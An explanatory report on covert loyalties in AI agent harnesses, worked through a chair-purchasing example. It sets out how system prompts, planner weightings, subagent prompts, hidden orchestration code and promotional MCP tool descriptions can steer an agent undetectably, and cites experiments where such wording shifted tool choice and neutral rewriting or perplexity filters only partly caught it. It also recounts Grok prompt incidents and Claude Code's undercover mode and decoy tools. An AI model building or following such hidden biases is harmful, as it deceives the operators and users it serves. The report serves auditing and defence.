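# Hidden instructions and covert loyalties in the software around AI agents

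## What surrounds the model in an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for someone by joining a language model to ordinary program code. By itself, the model only receives and returns text. A program around it, which engineers call the harness or sometimes the scaffold, opens files, searches catalogues and sends orders. The harness writes most of what the model reads, gives it a list of possible actions, runs the actions specified in the model's output, and keeps the record from which the next step starts. The deployed agent is the model together with the harness, tools and settings that people use it with.

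*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming, and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. It divides the harness into seven parts: the loop that alternates between the model and its actions, the connection to the model's provider, the tools, the memory, the permissions and safety checks, the handling of subagents (separate model sessions that the harness gives part of a task), and the extension points that let other people add to it. The smallest harness in the collection has about 100 lines of code, while the largest products have around a million.

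Everything that passes between the user and the model goes through the harness, so whoever writes or edits the harness can change whom the agent serves without changing the model. A company could choose a well-tested model and still end up with an agent that works partly for somebody else.

### One turn of a purchasing agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy office equipment, and an employee types, "Order 400 desk chairs from one of our approved suppliers." The company has approved two suppliers, A and B. They offer the same chair at the same price, with the same delivery date and guarantee, so the company has no reason to prefer either, and a steady preference for A must come from something other than the merits of the offer. Someone with access to the harness wants the agent to favor A without the company knowing. That person might work for the firm that sells the agent, for the company's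 IT department, or for a contractor who maintains one of the tools.

Real purchasing agents differ in how much they may do alone. *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, a guide from the consultancy BCG, distinguishes agents that only recommend, agents that do the work but need a person's approval for significant decisions, and agents that decide and act within set boundaries. A clear majority of companies keep a human in control. Albania's government has announced a similar division for public contracts. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology is to support every step while people make the decisions. Human approval gives limited protection in the chair example because the person who approves the order reads a comparison that the agent prepared.

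A turn starts when the employee sends the sentence and ends when the agent replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in between for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A purchasing agent goes through much the same steps.

The harness begins by building a request, a structured block of data for the company that hosts the model. The request carries text in three places:

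- The system prompt holds standing instructions that the user usually never sees. It sits in a top-level instruction field or, in some protocols, in a system message.
- The messages hold the conversation so far. Each has a role that marks whom it speaks for: "system" and "developer" for the application, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies.
- The tool definitions describe the actions on offer.

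For the chair purchase, the system prompt might state that the agent buys for the company and follows the company's purchasing policy. The tool definitions might describe tools for fetching quotes and placing an order.

In OpenAI's scheme, Bolin explains, a message's role also determines how much weight the model should give it, with system text first, then developer, user and assistant text. Codex puts up to four messages of its own before whatever the user typed. One, in the developer role, describes file permissions and when to ask for approval. Another developer message can hold instructions from a configuration file. A message in the user role can gather standing instructions from several other sources, and a last one, also in the user role, describes the working directory and the command shell. OpenAI's server then puts a system message, the tool definitions and the instruction field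 in front of all of these.

A tool definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that Anthropic's servers turn the definitions into text and build them into a system prompt, ahead of the instructions from the operator (the company or person that builds or configures the agent for its users). The guide calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, and advises developers to state when the model should and should not use a tool. Descriptions are therefore meant to contain instructions, even if they look like technical documentation to someone skimming the code.

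The model now answers with either a message for the user or a tool call. For the chairs, it would first return a call to the quotes tool, with the item and quantity as arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. This code usually belongs to the harness, though the model's provider runs it for a few tools such as web search. The harness checks that it permits the call, runs the quotes tool and appends the result to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation to the model again. Anthropic's protocol puts the result in a message with the user role, although no user wrote it.

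Next the model receives two identical quotes and returns a second tool call, to place an order with A or B. The harness may pause for a person's approval. It then places the order, appends the confirmation and queries the model again. When the model returns an ordinary message instead of another tool call ("I have ordered 400 chairs from supplier A"), the harness shows it to the employee and the turn ends. This turn took two tool calls, but a single turn can involve hundreds, according to Bolin.

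The model has a limited view of all this. It keeps no record of its own between requests, so it relies on the history sent with each one. Codex resends the full history every time, but when the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute. The model also cannot look inside a tool. Anthropic notes that the model receives the schema and the result, but never the code that produced the result. If the quotes tool dropped B from its output, the model would see only one supplier.

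### How much of the request the user never sees

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the harnesses of five coding agents add to what the user types. The agents are Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google), Qwen Code (Alibaba) and OpenCode (Anomaly). The paper calls this addition the instruction stack, meaning all the instruction text and tool definitions that the harness sends besides the user's words.

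The method did not require source code, which matters because Claude Code is closed source. The researchers listed all 1,911 stable releases of the five agents from before 25 August 2026. They ran each release once with the same 21-character prompt, in a fresh container with an empty working directory. They replaced the model provider's address with that of a server on their own machine, so each agent sent its requests there. Some agents contact a helper model first, for instance to title the session. The researchers set those requests aside and kept the first one meant for the main model. They captured this request from 1,886 releases; the other 25 failed before sending anything.

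In one request from Claude Code version 2.1.243, the 20 tool definitions take up 57,346 of the 74,078 characters, or 77.4%. The system prompt, which is what people usually mean by an agent's hidden instructions, takes up 9,517 characters, or 13%, and the user's prompt takes up 0.03%. The description of a single tool, which coordinates several agents at once, is 19,290 characters long, longer than all the instruction text in the request. The model may use this tool only if the user explicitly asks for that kind of coordination, a rule that appears in the tool's description but not in the system prompt.

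The other agents divide their requests differently.

| Agent | Releases captured | Tool definitions as share of request, latest release | Same share, median of all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 493 | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen Code | 120 | 72.3% | 52.5% |
| OpenCode | 907 | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| Codex | 174 | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 192 | 18.9% | 35.0% |

The gap between the last two columns reflects how much these stacks change between releases. The latest requests range from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code. The user's prompt makes up less than 0.1% of the request in all five stacks.

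That last figure is largely due to the very short prompt. Still, someone who typed 2,000 characters into Claude Code would have supplied less than 3% of the first request. The study looked only at first requests, and the stack's share falls later in a session as files, tool results and the model's replies accumulate after it. The capture can also understate the stack, since a harness may load more instructions later, when a task needs them. All five agents are for programming, so the percentages do not apply to purchasing software, though the structure of the request does.

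Length is also a poor guide to influence. Paixão and colleagues warn that their proportions describe how the text divides up, and they did not test how the text affects the model's behaviour. One short sentence could settle the choice between A and B even if thousands of characters about file formats have no effect on it. The study does show that in these agents nearly everything the model reads at the outset comes from the harness, and that in three of the five most of it lies outside the system prompt. Earlier experiments that the researchers cite found that changing the description in a tool's definition can alter how often models call the tool.

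The captures also show that a message's role does not reliably identify its author. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code both put their own text into user-role messages. These messages hold 14% of the instruction text in Qwen Code's latest release, and 60% of the facts about the environment and the session in Gemini CLI. Both agents also sometimes insert an assistant message, "Got it. Thanks for the context!", which the model never produced. Bolin's account of Codex describes similar user-role messages, and the purpose in each case is routine. But if someone put a line favouring supplier A into a user-role message during the chair order, the model would receive it as though the employee had asked for A, and a colleague who later read the log might also think the employee had.

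### What counts as a covert loyalty

The idea of a secretly loyal AI comes from work on models. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal, and their examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, makes explicit that someone must have deliberately caused the model to behave this way. The gravest worry concerns political power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a chief executive directs an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and each generation passes the loyalty on until it reaches military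 systems.

In that scenario the loyalty is in the model, and whoever wants to install it must influence how the model is trained. The person who wants A to get the chair order does not have to do that, so the definition has to cover the whole system. A covert loyalty is an intended and undisclosed tendency of a deployed agent to advance a particular principal's interests. A principal, in this wider use, is any person or organisation whose interests an agent serves. The purchasing agent's declared principal is the company, and a covert loyalty gives the agent another principal that the company does not know about.

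A loyalty in a deployed agent may also be hidden from different people than a loyalty in the model. Kwon and colleagues list operators among those from whom the loyalty is secret, but when the loyalty is in the harness, the operator may have put it there. The test is therefore whether the people the agent appears to work for know about it. In this example, those people are the company and the employee who wants chairs.

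The word "tendency" covers loyalties of very different breadth. Forethought's summary sorts secret loyalties on two scales. The first concerns when the loyalty operates, from a narrow trigger to a constant watch for opportunities. The second concerns what the model does, from a single fixed action to whatever it judges useful to the principal. Both scales also apply to a harness. A few lines of code that favour A on furniture orders above a certain value would be narrow on both. If the harness instead told the model to look after A's interests wherever they come up, the loyalty would be broad on both, because the model would decide when and how to act.

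Three other things can produce the same order for A, and none of them is a covert loyalty.

The company may have told its staff that ties go to A, for example because of a framework contract. If the operator copies that rule into the system prompt, the prompt may contain exactly the words that a dishonest insider would have chosen. The two cases differ outside the software, in what the staff know. Kwon and colleagues make a similar distinction for models, arguing that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can deal with a loyalty that a developer documents openly, but that a secret one is designed to escape them.

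An agent can favour a supplier by accident. The quotes tool might sort suppliers alphabetically, and the model might lean towards whichever it reads first, so Supplier A would win repeatedly although nobody intended it. Something comparable happened in July 2025, when xAI's deployed model Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. Kwon and colleagues cite the episode as a warning sign, but it is not a proven secret loyalty, because a secret loyalty must be intended and intention is hard to infer from behaviour alone.

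An outsider, meaning someone who had no part in building or configuring the agent, can inject text into it. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents a commercial form of this. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 legitimate companies behind web links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a link opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking it to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief whose assistant recommends a cloud supplier because of a button the chief clicked weeks earlier. The 50 prompts are evidence of attempts, and their effectiveness varied by assistant and over time.

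This last boundary is less firm than the other two. Once an assistant has stored such a sentence in its memory, the harness can supply it in later conversations, giving the agent a lasting, undisclosed bias towards someone. The remaining difference is how the text got in, which determines whether an investigator would search the saved memories and the links people clicked, or the work of the agent's builders and suppliers.

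An agent's orchestration code is the ordinary program code that decides which model call or tool runs next, what input it gets, and what happens to the result. No documented case proves a covert political loyalty in this code or in an agent's tool definitions. The attempts Microsoft found were commercial and came from outside.

### Three ways a harness can steer

A harness can cause an order for A by giving the model instructions, by limiting what the model can do, or by acting without it. Publicly documented features of Claude Code show that all three methods are routine engineering. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes small commands that users attach to fixed points in the agent's work, for example to protect files or tidy code.

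**Telling the model.** A hook can add text to what the model reads at the start of a session, e.g. a reminder of a project's conventions. In the purchasing agent, a sentence favouring A could sit in the system prompt, in the description of the quotes tool or in a message. Because the model interprets the sentence, it may apply it to situations that the writer never thought of, but it may also ignore the sentence or mention it to the employee. The text must also appear in the request to the model, where a capture like that of Paixão and colleagues would pick it up.

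**Limiting the model.** A hook can also inspect a tool call before it runs and block it. In Anthropic's example, a hook blocks edits to certain files and sends the model a message explaining why. The purchasing harness could reject orders to B, offer an ordering tool whose schema accepts only A, or remove B from the quotes. The model may then reason fairly about the options that are left. How much a captured request would show depends on where the limit is applied. The first request would include the restricted schema, but a filter inside the quotes tool would leave only a list with one name on it. Limits can also be incomplete. Anthropic warns that a model blocked from changing a protected file with the editing tools can still change it through shell commands, and a purchasing model with web search might find B on its own.

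**Acting without the model.** Some hooks run after the model has done its part. One of Anthropic's examples reformats every file the model edits, and when it succeeds, nothing appears in the conversation. Another answers a permission request on the user's behalf, so the person never sees it, although the transcript notes that a hook allowed it. Anthropic recommends hooks because they act every time, whether or not the model would have chosen the action. Orchestration code in the purchasing agent could just as reliably change the supplier's name from B to A between the model's decision and the order. The model would have picked B, and everything it read and wrote would be consistent with honest purchasing. An investigator would have to read the code or compare the model's tool call with the order supplier A received to find the substitution.

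## Loyalties written into system prompts and planner prompts

Someone who wants the purchasing agent to favour supplier A can try adding one sentence to the system prompt. This takes no programming, and the company that made the model has already trained it to follow instructions there.

### Why the operator's text outranks the user's

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public description of how the company wants its models to behave, and the company trains them towards it. Every instruction gets one of five levels of authority:

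- Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them.
- System rules come from OpenAI, through the Spec or in a message that OpenAI adds to the request.
- Developer instructions come from the customer who builds a product on the model, i.e. the operator.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can displace.

Tool results, quoted documents and the model's own earlier replies have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. When two instructions conflict, the higher-level one takes precedence, or the later one if both are at the same level.

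OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026, but has kept the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". According to OpenAI's summary, as relayed in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints.

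So if the system prompt contains the rule "when offers are equal, order from A" and the employee types "treat our approved suppliers alike", the model should follow the system prompt. OpenAI defends giving developers this much room by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users should lose business to competitors. Competition may well deter restrictions that users encounter, but it won't deter a preference for A, because the employee's company cannot take its business elsewhere over something it has not noticed.

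Operators do face limits. OpenAI's red lines include "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" and eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that they did not change in October 2026. They apply more clearly to a political loyalty than to an instruction that breaks ties between chair sellers. OpenAI also commits to giving people insight into the important rules behind its models' behaviour, but only in its own consumer products. It encourages developers to do the same but does not require it.

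Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays roughly the same role for the Claude models as the Spec does for OpenAI's. It names Anthropic, operators and end users as the three kinds of principal that Claude serves. Claude should treat an operator somewhat as an employee treats a manager, following reasonable instructions even when the operator gives no reasons. Operators may restrict and adjust what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. Some honesty rules are also fixed. Mowshowitz highlights one in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, that Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know".

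It is debatable whether a hidden preference for A goes against those basic interests. On the day of the order, the company pays the same price for the same chairs. Any damage comes later, when A learns that it will win anyway and stops competing.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe what the companies are aiming for, and their actual models fall short. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the current Spec. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

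### How the harness assembles the text

An auditor who asks the vendor for the system prompt will probably get a file, but the model receives text that the harness assembles for each request from fragments in several places.

Some of it may come from the model's provider and be hidden even from the operator. In August 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer who collects system prompts on a weblog, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface, without supplying a system prompt. The model answered correctly, so something had sent it the date. Willison then supplied the system prompt "speak french" and got the date in French, so the hidden text was still there alongside his own. Another user extracted what appeared to be the hidden prompt, which also set a default for how wordy the answers should be. Willison thought the extract was probably accurate but could not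 confirm it. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that developers may not know that such system messages exist or what they contain. An operator may therefore be as unaware of the provider's instructions as the chair-buying employee is of the operator's.

The harness adds other fragments later in a session. In April 2026, version 0.128.0 of Codex gained a command that keeps the agent working until it judges a goal complete or runs out of budget. According to Willison, the feature seems to consist mainly of two prompt files that the harness injects at the end of a turn. Someone who captured only the first request of a session would miss them. Under OpenAI's ranking, a later developer instruction also overrides an earlier one. A purchasing agent could start with a fair rule for comparing suppliers and receive a different one just before it decides.

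A feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on for certain users or occasions, can control whether a fragment appears in the prompt. Two employees of the same company can therefore run the same release while their models receive different instructions. The file that holds the fragment does not necessarily show when the flag is on.

Memory features add text that nobody wrote as an instruction. Cornelißen explains that under the current Spec, preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, and the model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. These sensible rules depend on the model being able to tell an inference from an instruction. Suppose the employee once chose A because B was closed for a holiday, and a memory feature recorded "prefers A". If the harness copies that note into the developer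 message, the model receives it as an explicit statement with the operator's authority.

Subagents split the prompt text up further. When Willison examined Claude Code's requests in June 2025, one tool definition described how the main model could start a separate session to search through files. The main model wrote the task, the subagent returned a single message, and the user did not see that message unless the main model passed it on. The definition also advised that the subagent's outputs "should generally be trusted", which is reasonable for a file search. In a purchasing agent built the same way, the main model might delegate the comparison of suppliers to a subagent whose own prompt favours supplier A. The main model would receive a short report recommending A, and nothing in its own instructions would explain why. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new Spec forbids the model to get round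 restrictions by delegating. That rule governs what the model does, but here the bias comes from the person who wrote the subagent's prompt.

There may be no single file that shows what the model receives, and some files may be harmless until the harness combines them. The reliable record is the complete series of requests, including those to subagents.

### Success criteria that favour A without naming it

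Many agents start a large task by planning it. A planner prompt contains the instructions for the model call that divides the task into steps and sets the criteria for choosing among options. Later calls carry out the plan, often without access to the reasoning behind it.

Criteria can decide between A and B even when neither name appears. Suppose a planner prompt requires a score out of ten on each of four criteria, weighted 0.5 for price, 0.2 for delivery, 0.2 for guarantee and 0.1 for "established relationship". Each supplier's total is the weighted sum of its scores. For the identical chairs, A and B score the same on the first three criteria, so only the relationship score can separate them. If A has supplied the company before and scores 10 while B scores 0, A leads by 0.1 × 10, or one point, and gets the order.

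The criterion can also put A first when A is more expensive. Suppose the price score falls by one point for every per cent an offer is above the cheapest. If A raises its price by 2%, it loses 0.5 × 2, or one point, which cancels its advantage and leaves the two suppliers level. With any smaller increase, A still wins. On a $60,000 order, the company could pay nearly $1,200 too much, and the comparison it approved would still put A first. The advantage also lasts, because B cannot build a relationship with a company that never orders from it.

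A planner can have the same effect through the order of the steps. A plan might direct the agent to ask the established supplier first and to seek another quote only if that supplier cannot deliver. This saves time, but if the established supplier can deliver, the agent never considers B.

A purchasing manager could credibly defend either rule, since known suppliers cause fewer surprises and comparing every offer takes effort. A reader can't tell from the prompt's text whether someone chose the rule, or set its weight, to benefit A.

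Published prompts commonly include defaults that lean towards particular products. The system prompt of Google's Gemini CLI contained a list of technologies to prefer when the user had not specified any, which Willison copied out in June 2025. For mobile apps it recommended Compose Multiplatform or Flutter, together with Material Design. Google makes Flutter and Material Design. The list also recommended Meta's React for websites, and there are good engineering reasons for defaults, such as sticking to tools the model handles well. Google published the prompt with the rest of the source code, so it was not covert. Still, a developer who asked for "a phone app" and got one in Flutter would probably not have guessed that the prompt had influenced the choice.

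### The Grok incidents of 2025

The best-documented political cases concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. These cases are known in large part because millions of people could ask Grok questions.

In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation, read the reasoning it displayed, and found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it. In a post that Willison preserves, co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected so that users could see its instructions to Grok. Of the known cases, this comes closest to an explicit loyalty clause, because the instruction named its beneficiaries and told the model what to leave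 out. Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help, but nobody outside xAI can confirm that.

In a cruder episode in May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI again attributed the behaviour to the prompt. It said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change on 14 May directing the account to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. The company promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review, and began publishing its prompts. It is less obvious than in February whom the change was meant to serve, because it pushed a theme and did not protect a person. The change was also very badly targeted, since an instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have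 attracted far less attention.

In early July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison read the published system prompt and guessed that the trouble came from a passage permitting politically incorrect claims if the model could substantiate them. A few days later, xAI blamed different text, including a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. That line did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Willison had picked out the wrong lines because the operative ones were missing from the text he read. He also cites the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation, since similar tweaks did not push other companies' models into anything comparable. If Bicking is right, the prompt triggered behaviour that the model's training had made possible.

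The second problem was that the newly released Grok 4 tended to consult Musk's views on controversial subjects. Willison recorded one search of X that combined Musk's account name with the words Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because it was made by xAI, looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. By this account, the behavior came from the model's own inference, which it could act on because it had a search tool. No one has produced an instruction telling it to consult Musk.

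xAI nevertheless repaired it in the prompt. It added a line requiring that responses come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The fix had an awkward consequence. If the line worked, the underlying tendency was presumably still in the model, and a developer who built a different harness around Grok 4, without that line, could have got it back. A prompt can hold down a bias as well as introduce one, so the same model may look partial or impartial according to the text around it.

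### Concealment instructions in Claude Code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code in a routine release. Until then, it had chosen not to publish the agent's prompts, although outsiders could capture many of them. Developers who read the code found two features relevant to hidden instructions.

One was an "undercover mode" for Anthropic's own staff when they used the agent on public software projects. It added instructions to keep internal code names and any mention of AI involvement out of the descriptions of changes. The innocent reading is that Anthropic did not want to leak the names of unreleased models, which explains most of the text but explains the silence about AI less well. That silence kept information from the projects' maintainers, who might have wanted to know what had written the code they were accepting. The mode was not a covert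 loyalty, because it was concealing AI involvement from the maintainers and not from the agent's user, an Anthropic employee. It also did not plainly break Anthropic's rule about denying being an AI, which applies when somebody sincerely asks.

The other feature could add definitions of nonexistent tools to the request sent to the model, apparently to corrupt the data of competitors who collect Claude's traffic to train their own models. These decoys served Anthropic's interests, and most users would not have known about them, but nothing in the leaked code suggests that they were meant to change what the agent did for its users.

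These two features show that a respectable product can contain conditional instructions to conceal something and tool definitions whose real function differs from their apparent one. Neither is evidence of disloyalty. Anyone who captured requests from an ordinary customer's machine would also have missed the undercover text, because the harness added it only for Anthropic's employees.

### Whether readers would catch a plain-text clause

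There is a reasonable argument that nobody would try to install a loyalty in plain text, because too many people could read it. The plotter would have to change the prompt the company actually uses in every system meant to be loyal, ensure that only allies could see it, and prevent users from extracting it. Since colleagues edit prompts all the time, the plotter would also need a way to restore the clause after an innocent revision. On this argument, anyone who could do all this would have easier options.

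The February 2025 instruction to Grok supports the argument, since users found it by asking an obvious question. System prompts are often easy to extract. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its prompt in several ways, got the same text each time and concluded that it was genuine. Existing tools can record every request made by agents that run on the user's own computer, such as Claude Code.

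The premises fit a plot inside a leading AI company, where the loyalty has to reach every copy of a widely used model and go undetected by a large technical staff. They fit the case of the chairs much less well, because whoever favours A only needs to alter one prompt in one product.

How many people can read the prompt also depends on where the harness runs. If the purchasing agent runs on the vendor's servers, its requests go to the model's provider without passing through the customer's machines, so the customer can't capture them. The customer can still ask the agent for its prompt, but the reply may be misleading. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, appeared to have obtained its system prompt. Willison pointed out that Heavy might have run a web search and found the published prompt of ordinary Grok 4 instead. A company can also publish its prompt,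 but the "MechaHitler" affair showed that a published prompt can differ from the one in use.

A reader who sees the right text still has to recognise its purpose, which is hard because working prompts are full of unexplained peculiarities. The base instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, for example, banned mentions of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, presumably for a reason. Next to a line like that, a weight of 0.1 for an established relationship looks like a sensible routine setting. Software that scans prompts for contradictions would also miss it, because it doesn't contradict anything.

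The person who uses this disguise gives up some control. A clause that names A works whenever A is on the list, but a criterion works only while A scores best on it. If a third supplier with an even longer record joins the list, that supplier gets the orders. The argument from readers is therefore sound for a clause that names its beneficiary in a product whose prompts people can obtain. It gives little reassurance about a biased criterion, or about any text in a closed product that few people can read.

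### What the model can refuse

A model's refusal is a safeguard when the model can see that something is wrong. If the system prompt ordered it to report that B is out of stock, and the quotes tool returned 400 chairs available from B, the model would see the contradiction. Obeying would mean lying to the employee, and a well-trained model might decline or disclose the instruction. Cornelißen reports an example from OpenAI's Spec in which an agent that pays invoices automatically should stop and check with the user if the bank details on an invoice have changed. Mowshowitz adds that the new Spec directs models to flag evidence of compromised oversight.

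"When offers are equal, order from A" contains no such signal. Thousands of companies have preferred suppliers, and a model that objected to every preference would be useless for purchasing. The preference would be a covert loyalty if the company didn't know about it, but nothing the model reads shows whether the company knows. OpenAI concedes in the Spec that in applications built on its programming interface, the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is a user distinct from the developer. The weighted criteria give the model even less to object to, because it only has to add up the scores honestly.

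False information in a prompt can also make an honest model serve a hidden interest. System prompts often supply facts that the model could not have learned in training. In August 2026 the prompt of Claude Opus 5 included a notice about US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two models in June. According to the notice, these events came after the model's training data ended, so the notice was the model's only source for them. That information was accurate and useful, but a purchasing prompt could contain an invented record of late deliveries by B, and the model would then steer the company away from B in good faith. The Opus 5 notice also included an instruction to check for newer information whenever the model could search. A purchasing agent with access to delivery records could likewise check the claim about B, if it had any reason to doubt it.

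The employee can ask the agent why it chose A. According to Cornelißen, the current Spec says models should fully and correctly answer questions about how they used context, so a model that had followed a tie-break rule should mention it. Asking takes almost no effort and would expose the simplest kind of clause. It would not expose a clause in a subagent's prompt, because the main model receives only the subagent's recommendation. Nor would it expose a loyalty written into the planner's criteria, because the truthful answer would be that A had the higher score.

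## How tool definitions steer an agent's choices

A preference for supplier A could be written into the purchasing agent's tool definitions just as well as into its system prompt, where an auditor who suspects favouritism will probably start. Developers write tool definitions to influence which tool the model calls, and in several of the coding agents described earlier, the definitions fill more of the request than the system prompt does.

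Suppose that A and B each give the agent their own ordering tool, so that picking a tool means picking a supplier. Such tools often reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for outside servers to supply tools and their definitions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) explains that when an agent connects, the harness requests each server's tool definitions, in which the descriptions can be any text of any length. Common agent frameworks (ready-made software for building a harness) copy these descriptions word for word into what the model reads.

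The model chooses tools based only on their definitions, so it cannot distinguish a tool that finds the best price from one that is merely described as doing so.

Whoever writes the tool definitions can use them to make the model more likely to choose one tool, give it instructions about other tools, or limit what an order can contain. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

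### Wording that makes a tool more attractive

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, reports an early controlled experiment on tool descriptions. The team took test cases in which a user's request needs exactly one tool, added a second tool with the same function and arguments, and edited only the second tool's description. They ran every case in both orders because order strongly affected which tool the models chose. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second.

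When the order of the tools was balanced, adding one assertive sentence that praised a tool's effectiveness and urged its use gave the edited tool more than seven times as many correct uses as the unedited version, in both models. A claim that the developers actively maintained the tool produced a ratio of 4.3 for GPT-4.1 but only 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mentions of famous companies and people helped with GPT-4.1 but hardly at all with Qwen. Combining several edits produced ratios of 12.2 and 11.2. The researchers then compared the edits across ten models, and the assertive sentence and the combined edit outperformed the others in most of them.

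The models did their tasks about as well as before. GPT-4.1 used at least one tool correctly in 81.0% of cases with identical descriptions and in 80.6% with the combined edit. Someone who tested only whether the agent completed its tasks would have missed that nearly all the work had moved to one provider.

Faghih and colleagues proposed giving models a trustworthy record of each tool's past performance, but they did not test this or any other defence. They doubted that making models less sensitive to wording would be enough, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does.

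*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did test defences, in a setting closer to a marketplace. The study used ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five real competing tools and 100 user requests for each task. The model that chose the tools also acted as the attacker, rewriting one tool's name and description over up to ten rounds, guided by how often the agent had picked that tool. With five similar tools, a fair share of selections is about 20%.

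In the first defence, the agent's model rewrote every tool description in neutral language before choosing a tool. The table gives the average share of requests that went to the promoted tool.

| Model | Original text | Promoted text | Promoted text, neutrally rewritten | Text tuned against the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
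| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

Neutral rewriting worked much better against blunt praise than against the tuned descriptions. Grok 3 Mini chose tools with a fixed promotional ending, adapted from the experiments of Faghih and colleagues, 89.5% of the time, and rewriting cut that to 22.7%. The tuned descriptions presumably relied more on what looked like factual content, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

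The second defence used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, to filter out suspicious descriptions. It failed because the promoted descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, and the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely.

### Newer models and newer experiments

Newer models have replaced the ones tested in those two papers, so the papers' numbers apply only to older models. Experiments from 2026 found the same kind of effect in later models.

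Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether ordinary sales language is enough to sway an agent's choice of tool. In two studies with hypotheses fixed in advance, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, had to call one of two tools. The added praise, such as calling a tool world-class or popular with developers, contained no checkable claim. Four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share from 47% to 90% for mini and from 53% to 96% for nano. A verifiable specification helped a tool only about as much as one superlative did. The effect of the combined praise was smaller, at 31 and 35 percentage points, in subject areas that Wang had held back until the analysis was settled.

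Praise also led the models to choose some tools that were unsuitable for the task. Some of the praised tools had a numerical limit that was too low, such as a maximum file size. With praise, nano's choices of these tools rose from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. Neither model picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. If the same is true of suppliers, praise might lead an agent to choose A when its delivery time is a few days too long, but not when A states that it doesn't deliver to the company's country.

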